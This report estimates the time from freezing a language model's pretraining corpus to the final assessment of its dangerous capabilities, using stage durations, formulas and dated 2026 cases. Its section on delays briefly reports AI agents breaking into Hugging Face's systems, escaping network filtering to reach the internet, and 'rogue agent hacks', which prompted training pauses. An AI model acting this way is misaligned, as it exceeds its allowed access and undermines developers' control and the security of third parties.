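# The time lag between freezing a pretraining corpus and measuring the trained model's capabilities

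## What is frozen, what is tested, and the steps between

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The company building it has to settle most of that collection, the pretraining corpus, before the main stage of training starts. It finds out what the finished model can do only after training and testing, including whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The gap between those two points is usually several months, though this is an inference because developers rarely publish the date on which they settled the corpus.

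The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, lists six stages in developing and deploying an AI model: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. It adds that the stages often overlap and that the public knows little about how companies develop the most advanced models. The list has no separate entries for pilot runs or mid-training, which both matter for the lag between freezing the corpus and testing the model.

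### The calendar of one run

Developers and data workers first collect raw text and other material, clean it and put it into a uniform format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, lists typical sources: public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic then filtered this material, for instance to remove duplicates. Filtering can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, as Bengio and colleagues note. The result is a pool of candidate data, none of which is frozen yet.

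Developers then choose the data mix, deciding how much code, web text and scientific papers to include and which filters to apply. To compare candidate mixes, they train a small model on each in what they call pilot runs, assuming that the ranking will hold at full size. The small models are not released. Changing the mix afterwards requires another round of pilot runs, which takes much less compute than full-size training.

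The corpus freeze is the date after which the main corpus for a training run no longer changes. A developer who wants a different mix of data after this point has to start again or try to correct the model with later training. Engineers usually still have to convert the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a model reads), shuffle it, copy it to the training machines and check that these steps introduced no errors.

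During pretraining, the training software runs the model through the corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves copies along the way, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and can test these for an early indication of the final model's capabilities. The result of pretraining is the base model. The developer can then add knowledge and train new habits, but removing something the model has already learned is much harder.

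Mid-training further trains the base model on a smaller, selected or newer dataset. It might update the model's knowledge or improve its ability in a field like mathematics. A developer can then build several released models from the improved base. Companies differ on where mid-training ends and the next step begins.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for good outputs and penalised for bad ones, as judged by people or by automatic checks, such as whether code runs. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the result, so this step produces many snapshots, and the model's behaviour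 can still change a lot between them.

Post-training has become a more important part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a test at the end of pretraining captures less of the final model than it once did. Post-training may also come to include formal stops. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

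Dangerous capability evaluations test whether the model could seriously help someone cause severe harm. Some are quick sets of questions or tasks that a computer grades. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on one virology test with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Others take longer because they need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and rate what they get. Biology red-teamers gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insight matches a world-leading specialist's. In an uplift trial, experimenters compare people who have the model with people who don't. The developer can keep training after these tests, but must test the model again if it becomes materially stronger.

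This testing can begin before post-training ends. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a two-layer arrangement in which the end of a pretraining or post-training run can trigger general capability checks. The results help determine whether the heavier tests for severe risks are necessary.

In the final assessment, the developer decides which capability thresholds the model has reached. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to make a new one. These conclusions depend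 on judgement as much as on measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar process, which starts with scalable automated tests, adds expert red-teaming and outside evidence, and ends with what the company calls a holistic judgement.

Such a conclusion can become firmer over time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did reach it. The gap ends on the second date, so measuring to the first would make it 14 days too short.

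After the final assessment, developers can mostly change only the safeguards, who gets access, and whether to release the model. Sometimes the result also affects training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it.

Staff may start using a model well before the developer publishes its conclusions about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records a 24-hour internal review, meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff then got an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic published the card on 7 April. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate phase, with its own monitoring, between research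 and external deployment. Release is the last step, and how much the developer can still adjust afterward depends on the form of release. A company that hosts the model can tighten filters or withdraw access, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Which version gets tested

A base model is a poor subject for dangerous capability evaluations. Because it is trained to continue text, a question about how to culture a virus may get an answer, or it may get five more exam-style questions. The model has also had little training in using tools or sustaining long tasks, which a real cyberattack would require. Testers can improve its score by putting worked examples in the prompt, but a low score might still reflect the format rather than a lack of knowledge. Post-training also adds capability, so the base model's score would be out of date by release.

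The finished assistant is hard to evaluate for a different reason: it refuses harmful requests. If it declines to plan the synthesis of a pathogen, evaluators don't learn whether it could have. Developers therefore make a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but lacks the safeguards that cause refusals. This is roughly the model an attacker would have after finding a reliable way around the safeguards, or after stealing the weights and training away the refusals.

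According to its cards, Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and evaluates several of them. It bases its final determination on the release candidate (the version it intends to ship) and the trend across earlier snapshots. For Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the results in red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests on known weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests on novel weapons ran on the final version. The helpful-only model also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but Anthropic judged this too minor to affect its conclusions.

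In its summary of the same findings, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot, which is inconsistent with the detailed description a few pages later. The detailed description is probably the more reliable one, but the discrepancy shows that "we tested the model" can refer to tests of more than one snapshot.

Developers also test earlier snapshots to save time. Red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview took longer than the automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then compared automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. Google DeepMind likewise ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then did limited extra testing on the final one.

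This seems a reasonable trade, but it depends on automated tests that can distinguish two snapshots. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. Two snapshots that both score near the top of a test will look alike even if one is noticeably stronger. The company partly allows for this by reporting the highest score from any snapshot or variant. OpenAI makes a related allowance by treating a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better prompts and tools may later reveal more of the same model's capabilities.

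The routine looks stable for now. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards at length, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the November 2026 card for Anthropic's next model (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip laborious work, such as uplift trials, that would be unlikely to change the risk assessment, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

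### The gap as a sum

Write L for the gap, the time from corpus freeze to final assessment. Then

L = P + B + M + E − O

where

- P is the preparation that remains after the freeze,
- B is pretraining, up to the finished base model,
- M is later training, meaning mid-training and post-training up to the release candidate,
- E is testing, from the first evaluation that feeds the final assessment to the assessment itself,
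- O is the overlap, the time that the other terms count more than once.

In a hypothetical example, preparation lasts 2 weeks, pretraining 12, post-training 10 and testing 8. The gap is 32 weeks if these steps run one after another, or 27 if the first 5 weeks of testing overlap with post-training. Idle time, such as a pause while engineers repair a cluster or build a safeguard, counts as part of the step it delays.

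The choice of snapshot matters so much for planning because of the overlap term. Testing lengthens the gap only by the part that continues after training ends. In the invented case, a developer could start the slow trials three weeks earlier, on an earlier snapshot, and have 11 weeks of testing instead of 8 without lengthening the 27-week gap. But more of the evidence would then come from a model that is less like the one released.

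### Three intervals that resemble the gap

Published dates seldom give either end of L. People reach for the nearest dates they can find, and these measure something else.

| Interval | Starts at | Ends at | How it differs from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap (L) | Corpus freeze | Final assessment | |
| Cutoff to release | Date of the latest training data the developer states | Release | The start can fall before or after the freeze; the end usually falls after the assessment |
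| Start of training to release | First day of pretraining | Release | Misses preparation after the freeze; includes any wait between assessment and release |
| End of pretraining to release | Finished base model | Release | Misses preparation and all of pretraining |

The interval from knowledge cutoff to release is the easiest to find and the easiest to misread. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5 and published the card on 24 July, 54 to 84 days later depending on the day in May. For Fable 5.1, with a June cutoff and a card dated 1 September, the interval is 63 to 92 days. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months, and post-training and testing add to that, so there would have been little time for all three if the newest data had been part of the main corpus. It seems more likely that some of that data arrived in mid-training or later, after the main corpus had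 frozen, in which case the gap between freeze and release is longer than the dates suggest. This is an inference from the dates, as Anthropic does not publish when it freezes its corpora.

Counting from the data cutoff can also overstate the gap between freezing the corpus and testing the model. If a developer stops collecting data in January, spends two months on filtering and pilot runs, and freezes the corpus in March, the count will be two months too long.

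The time from the start of training to release leaves out only the preparation before training, so it is closest to the lag between freezing the corpus and measuring the model when preparation is short and release soon follows the assessment. The time from the end of pretraining to release is how long a developer takes to turn a base model into a product. It leaves out all of pretraining, so it doesn't measure the delay between choosing the data and learning the result.

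All three depend on a release date, and a release can be delayed or never happen for reasons unrelated to how long testing took. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work. Any interval that ends at general release therefore has no end date for that model, although the gap itself ended when Anthropic reached its conclusions, no later than 7 April.

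## How long each step takes

Developers publish more about the length of pretraining than about any other step, and exact figures come mostly from companies that release their model weights. For the largest closed models, outsiders have to estimate the length from chip counts or from dates the companies mention in passing.

### Preparing the data

Developers hardly ever publish how long data preparation takes, before or after the corpus freeze, so the best guide is the amount of work.

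The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes that work for Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model from November 2026. The company's engineers began with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. They sorted these by subject, filtered each subject separately, and added code and scanned documents. The final mixture held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Some were repeated during training, which used 23.8 trillion tokens in total.

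The engineers also tested every proposed change to the mix on a series of small models, from about 0.3 billion to 6 billion active parameters. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. Beam has 23.4 billion of them, out of 501 billion in total.) They trained each small model on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so the compute grew with the square of the size. One run of the 6-billion model would have used about a fifteenth of the final run's compute, which takes up to 18 days on a tenth of the final cluster. A team that goes through several rounds of such tests could easily spend months on the mix before it freezes the corpus.

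The work after the freeze is lighter, and only that work counts towards the gap. If each token takes four bytes, Beam's training data fills about 95 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit link can copy in 21 hours. Checking the converted data for errors probably takes longer than copying it. For a well-prepared team, a week seems a reasonable low estimate and a month a reasonable high one, but both are guesses that no published dates support.

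### Pretraining

The length of a pretraining run follows from four numbers:

T = C / (n × s × u)

where

- C is the total number of operations (mostly multiplications and additions) in the run,
- n is the number of chips,
- s is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second,
- u is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mainly by waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

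An illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, takes about 72 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster does 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run takes 6.25 million seconds. With half the chips, it takes 145 days. With all the chips but 21% utilisation, which is Reflection AI's figure for Beam, it takes 138 days.

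A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when it computes with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so the peak speed and the utilisation have to refer to the same format. Otherwise the estimate will be off by about a factor of two.

The formula can also underestimate training time when the inputs seem right. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Reflection AI used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 21% utilisation the run should have lasted 12 days. The company reports "under four weeks". Part of the difference may come from how the engineers counted operations. Some of it probably comes from the early part of the run, because the 21% describes steady running and the reported 92.3% productive cluster time applies only towards the end.

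The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that pretraining its V3 model took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which works out at 54 days. By the same rule of thumb, Beam needed about as many operations as V3. Beam's cluster was in theory more than seven times as fast, but its run took about half as long as V3's. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that extra chips save less time than a formula with fixed utilisation predicts.

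### The longest run worth making

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the length of training runs for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date for the 38 models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they came out and had an estimated training time. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

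Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and older methods. Epoch AI modelled this as an opportunity cost, and a stripped-down version of the model fits in a few lines. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can spend a fixed amount on chips per month. Hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts x years before the deadline then delivers effective compute proportional to

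x × e^(−g x)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when x = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold per year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. So g = ln 4.05 = 1.40, and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's own median of 8.6 months, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The best run length depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It is about 12 months if they improve twofold a year and under 6 months if they improve sixfold. Epoch AI also assumes smooth progress and leaves out growing budgets, reasoning that a developer can add new chips partway through a run.

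Effective compute changes little with run length near the nine-month optimum, which matters more for planning than the exact optimum. A run half as long still delivers 82% of the maximum effective compute, and a three-month run delivers about two thirds. The last few months of a nine-month run therefore add little effective compute and delay both the release and the first reliable measurement of the model's capabilities, so nine months makes more sense as a ceiling than as a target.

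On Epoch AI's trend, training runs would reach the ceiling around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If run length grows 1.4 times a year until then, runs would last five and a half months at the start of 2026 and seven and a half at the end. The few public figures from 2026 are shorter. Beam's run took less than one month, but Beam is too small to test a trend in the largest models. Gemini 4 is a better test, and its dates make a seven-month run unlikely.

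### Post-training

Post-training used to take very little chip time. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, or 0.2% of the total. Chips were not the constraint, and the work certainly took longer than the few hours this figure implies, since people had to collect examples and check outputs.

For Beam, reinforcement learning used more chip time than pretraining did. The main run used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 42,000 chip-weeks, compared with fewer than 25,000 for pretraining. Reflection AI says the model's abilities kept improving as the company used more compute on this stage, "with no sign of a plateau". Such gains give a developer reason to continue, so the length of post-training now depends partly on when the developer chooses to stop.

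Adding chips shortens this stage less reliably than it shortens pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from attempts at tasks, and every attempt takes time. Beam made over 100 million attempts in the four weeks, with 110,000 running at once. If 110,000 were running throughout, the average attempt lasted at most 44 minutes. With tasks that last a day, each result would take much longer, and extra chips would mostly allow more attempts in parallel.

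The four weeks also exclude the other steps. Reflection AI put Beam through two stages of mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and separate safety training, then merged several specialised versions into one model. Six weeks from base model to release candidate would be quick for all of that.

### Testing

The length of the testing step is best documented for OpenAI's Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would expand its testing. OpenAI reached its final conclusion 25 days later, on 1 September.

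The 25 days don't cover all of the evaluation time, because some evaluations must have run before 7 August to produce the preliminary result. They may also include some time spent waiting. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluations met its new security requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to safer systems.

### Four dated cases

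For four well-known models, public dates cover several steps at once.

| Model | From | To | Days | Status of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | Pretraining announced as under way, 22 July 2026 | Model card for Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026 | 83 | Both documented, but the true start was earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | Press report that pretraining had finished, 24 March 2026 | Release, 23 April 2026 | 30 | Start reported and disputed, release documented |
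| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | 42 | Both documented |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 | Both documented, the first only to the month |

**Gemini 4.** Google's chief executive told investors on 22 July that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" (Pichai, 2026, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October. If pretraining began just before the call, pretraining, post-training and testing fitted into roughly 83 days.

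Pichai did not give a start date, so the run could have begun before his announcement. If everything after pretraining took six weeks, pretraining would have ended around 1 September, and a seven-month run, which would match Epoch AI's trend, would have begun around 1 February. Pichai could have announced the start of a run that was already almost six months old, but that would be odd. A run of two or three months fits better. Argon may also be a smaller member of the Gemini 4 family with a shorter run of its own, in which case we can infer little from the 83 days about the run Pichai described.

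Testing doesn't always end in a release. On the same call, Pichai mentioned that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, but Google DeepMind's list, which has entries up to 5 November, includes no card for it.

**GPT-5.5.** On 24 March journalists reported that OpenAI had recently finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Thirty days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and some outside observers argued that it must be a different model from Spud. Thirty days seemed too short for post-training and testing, and the price of $5 per million input tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, suggested a more ordinary-sized model.

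The observers were wrong about the model's identity, since OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, but they were probably right about the 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* says that some Nvidia employees tested the model for several weeks before release. If "several" means three, they had a usable version by 2 April, nine days after the report. One safety evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also drew on internal use of a "pre-final version". Nine days is hardly enough to turn a newly pretrained base model into a coding agent that a partner company can use, since Beam's reinforcement learning alone took four weeks.

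So either pretraining ended before 24 March, or the stage that ended then was one that the journalists' source called pretraining and others would call mid-training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on 11 March that the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world. If he meant reinforcement learning on Spud, pretraining had ended by then, at least 43 days before the release. Either way, the 30 days are not good evidence that a developer can do post-training and testing in a month.

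**Claude Mythos Preview.** The 42 days between internal use and the system card leave out pretraining and some post-training, which had already happened when staff received what Anthropic describes as the first early version on 24 February. The company had added the 24-hour review because early signs during training suggested a very capable model, and this lengthened the process by only one day. The next six weeks covered further post-training and both internal and outside testing.

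OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months on adversarial testing and improving the model's behaviour before releasing it. Judging by DeepSeek's later figures, computation took up very little of that time. The 2026 models went from base model to release much faster, even though post-training had become a much bigger job. The dates don't show exactly how much faster, because the 30-day figure for GPT-5.5 is unreliable and the 42-day count for Mythos Preview starts too late.

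### What makes a step run over

Hardware failures routinely slow pretraining. Meta reported in 2024 that, over 54 days of pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times, or about once every three hours. Engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, so each fault causes only a short delay, and Meta kept the cluster productive more than 90% of the time. If faults grow in proportion to the number of chips, a 200,000-chip run would hit one about every 15 minutes. At that rate, the length of the run would depend heavily on how quickly the system can save and reload checkpoints.

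A fault that nobody notices for weeks, such as corrupted data or a training process that slowly becomes unstable, causes a much longer delay because engineers have to return to an old checkpoint or start again. If a developer abandons the 72-day run on day 30 and starts over, training takes 102 days, plus any time spent working out what went wrong.

Outside testing can lengthen the last step because the developer doesn't control the testers' schedule. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, and could not finish its overall risk assessment until it had their results. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. Some of this work can start before the model exists and carry over from one model to the next, so it doesn't add to the lag. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) mentions that external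 experts had spent months helping to develop and test the company's cyber safeguards, the first of which it had deployed with GPT-5.2 in December.

The longest documented delays of 2026 were pauses after security incidents. In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments.

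A second pause followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its November account, OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is 11 days. Those dates are better evidence than the date of press reports such as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which appeared on 23 October and would suggest a pause of 33 days, three times as long.

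Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models, in its case for "several weeks" after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Safety work can also slow a step without stopping it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of whatever it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, a reinforcement learning run that spends most of its compute on generating attempts could therefore take up to a fifth longer. A model can also fail at the end of the process. On 28 September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised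 behaviour. Fixing such a problem usually requires more post-training and repeating some tests.

### Adding up the steps

These figures allow a rough low and high total for the gap, in weeks.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation after the freeze | 1 | 4 | Guess from the volume of data |
| Pretraining | 4 | 30 | Beam; Epoch AI's trend for late 2026 |
| Mid-training and post-training | 6 | 12 | Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning plus two for other stages; eight weeks of work plus about four of pauses like OpenAI's |
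| Testing | 4 | 8 | Astra's 25 days; Mythos Preview's 42 days plus two weeks for outside testers |
| Overlap | −3 | −2 | Assumption |
| Total | 12 | 52 | |

Pretraining accounts for 26 of the 40 weeks between the low and high totals. Replacing the 30-week run with the 72-day run from the worked example lowers the high total from 52 weeks to about 32, even with the pauses left in. The low total assumes that a company trains a model of Beam's size without serious trouble. None of the 2026 cases clearly had a seven-month pretraining run, so 52 weeks is better treated as a plan for a bad year than as the expected time.

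## Estimating the whole gap from published dates

Adding up the steps gives a gap of 12 weeks to a year, which is too wide a range to be much use for a particular model. An outsider can narrow it using the dates a developer publishes. None of them is the date of the corpus freeze, but most fall fairly predictably before or after it, and the minimum time needed for training and testing rules out some interpretations of the dates.

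Most people start with the interval from the stated training data cutoff to the release. It is related to the gap by

L = I + d − w

where

- I is the interval from the stated cutoff to the release,
- d is the number of days from the corpus freeze to the stated cutoff, which is negative if the freeze came later than the cutoff,
- w is the wait between the final assessment and the release.

Developers usually publish enough to work out I and sometimes w. Axios reported that OpenAI finished its final assessment of Astra on 1 September 2026 and launched the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, so w was two days (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nearly all of the uncertainty is in d.

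### What each published date marks

Developers state a training data cutoff mainly to tell users how recent the model's knowledge is. An estimate of the gap that starts from this date will be too short if the developer added newer text during training, and too long if they froze the corpus well after collecting the text.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the published cutoff probably makes the gap look too long. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a cutoff of January 2025 for a model released in November 2025, and describes it as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released in March 2025, has the same cutoff. Counting from 31 January gives a gap of 53 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 291 days for Gemini 3 Pro. Google more likely trained Gemini 3 Pro on text that was already some months old than became five times slower in eight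 months.

Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a stricter "reliable knowledge" cutoff, which it describes as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two are five months apart. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model has data up to July 2025, while the comparison table in *Claude Opus 5* lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, 76 days after the end of July and 229 days after the end of February.

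Measuring from the reliable cutoff tends to overestimate the gap, even for a model with no late additions. People keep writing about an event for years, so any corpus holds less text about its last few months than about earlier ones. The model's knowledge therefore becomes sparser before the data ends. For Haiku 4.5, the freeze may well lie between the two dates.

Anthropic gives the same month for both cutoffs of its newer models, January 2026 for Fable 5 and May 2026 for Opus 5. A web corpus simply frozen in those months should have thin coverage at the end, as Haiku 4.5's apparently did. The matching dates are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic now adds recent material on purpose late in training, though it may only have become less strict about what it calls "reliable".

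The EU's AI Act provides a newer source of dates by requiring developers to publish a summary of a model's training content. The form has a field for the latest date on which the developer acquired or collected data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The latest collection date will therefore almost always fall after the freeze, which makes it the worst of the published dates to count from. It is useful as a check, because a date well after any plausible freeze proves that the developer added data later.

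*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 summaries that its researchers found and 46 models that seem to need one but for which they found none. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose dates are particularly confusing, is one of the 46. The researchers gave the Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Outsiders can use the release date to approximate the date of the final assessment, which ends the gap. The release usually comes a little after that assessment, and the size of the error depends on which release they pick. Databases often give the date of the version they tested. One lists 6 August 2024 for GPT-4o, the date of an updated snapshot, although OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so using the later date adds 85 days to the estimate.

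### Claude Opus 5, worked through

Anthropic has published three dates that could be taken for the end of Opus 5's training data or the end of the work on it. The system card and the product page give a cutoff of May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the EU form, reports that some data was "acquired/collected up to July 2026" and that ClaudeBot, the company's web crawler, ran from March 2024 to July 2026. It also gives 23 July 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market, one day before the release date on the product page.

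Anthropic thus dates the end of the data to May in one place and July in another. It also gives Opus 5 a standing notice about the US government's June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and tells the model that these events happened after its training-data cutoff.

Both dates can be right because they measure different things. The May cutoff indicates how recent a news story the model is likely to know, while the July date covers everything Anthropic trained on. The EU summary lists several kinds of training data that would naturally arrive late and contain little news: prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, text from other models, user feedback, and data from employees' use of internal model versions. For example, a programmer's complaint in July about a bug can be used in post-training without teaching the model about that month's events.

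The July data cannot have been in the main corpus. Even if Anthropic collected it on 1 July, only 22 days remained before the model went on sale in the EU, and Reflection AI needed most of four weeks just to pretrain Beam.

The main corpus could have frozen in May, but it much more likely froze earlier, with the May material added later. The system card came out 54 to 84 days after the May cutoff, and the lowest total for the steps is 84 days. A May freeze would therefore require Anthropic to have frozen the corpus on May 1 and then matched the fastest documented time at every step.

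Counting back from 24 July gives a range for the freeze:

| Assumed gap | Basis | Implied freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 84 days | Lowest total of the steps | 1 May 2026 |
| 177 days | Middle of each range, with a 72-day pretraining run | 28 January 2026 |
| 226 days | High end of each range, with the same 72-day run | 10 December 2025 |

In the middle row, 2.5 weeks of preparation, 10.3 of pretraining, 9 of mid-training and post-training and 6 of testing, minus 2.5 for overlap, come to 25.3 weeks. On that estimate, the stated cutoff falls three or four months after the freeze, and the gap is two to three times as long as the interval from cutoff to release. The estimate is an inference. Anthropic's previous models, including the Opus 4.8 that Opus 5 replaced, have a cutoff of January 2026, which would fit the estimate if Opus 5 shares a base model with some of them.

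### Inferring a cutoff from what a model knows

An outsider can also ignore the stated dates and test the model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built a test from news events to find where a model's knowledge drops off. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic within each day, and had a language model write around 8,400 candidate questions. They selected by hand the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known in advance. For example, they accepted a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 and rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

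That leaves about seven questions per week. The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to say when it didn't know. DeepSeek's V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On 500 of the questions, the researchers compared these scores with those of two human annotators and got Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

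With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT looks for breaks where the average changes abruptly. It picks the set of breaks that minimises

(misfit within the segments) + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that stops it from adding a break for every wobble. If misfit is the squared distance of each score from its segment's average, which is a common choice, then splitting a stretch into n₁ and n₂ questions whose averages differ by D reduces the misfit by

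n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D²

The algorithm found two breaks for Claude Sonnet 4. The model's average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. At seven questions a week, the later break reduces the misfit by about 158 and the earlier one by only about 37, so the evidence for the earlier break is weaker.

| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Breaks found | Average score in each segment |
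|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

The last break often comes before the stated cutoff, by a month for Sonnet 4 and by ten months for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The test detects where dense knowledge ends, so its result is closer to a "reliable knowledge" cutoff than to a freeze date. Model size also matters, since the two Gemma models share a stated cutoff but have last breaks four months apart. Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before OpenAI's date.

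Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and the test scores a refusal as if the model did not know the answer. Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after its last break. If Anthropic had trained it to decline questions about anything later than December 2024, the test could not detect what the model had learned about January 2025.

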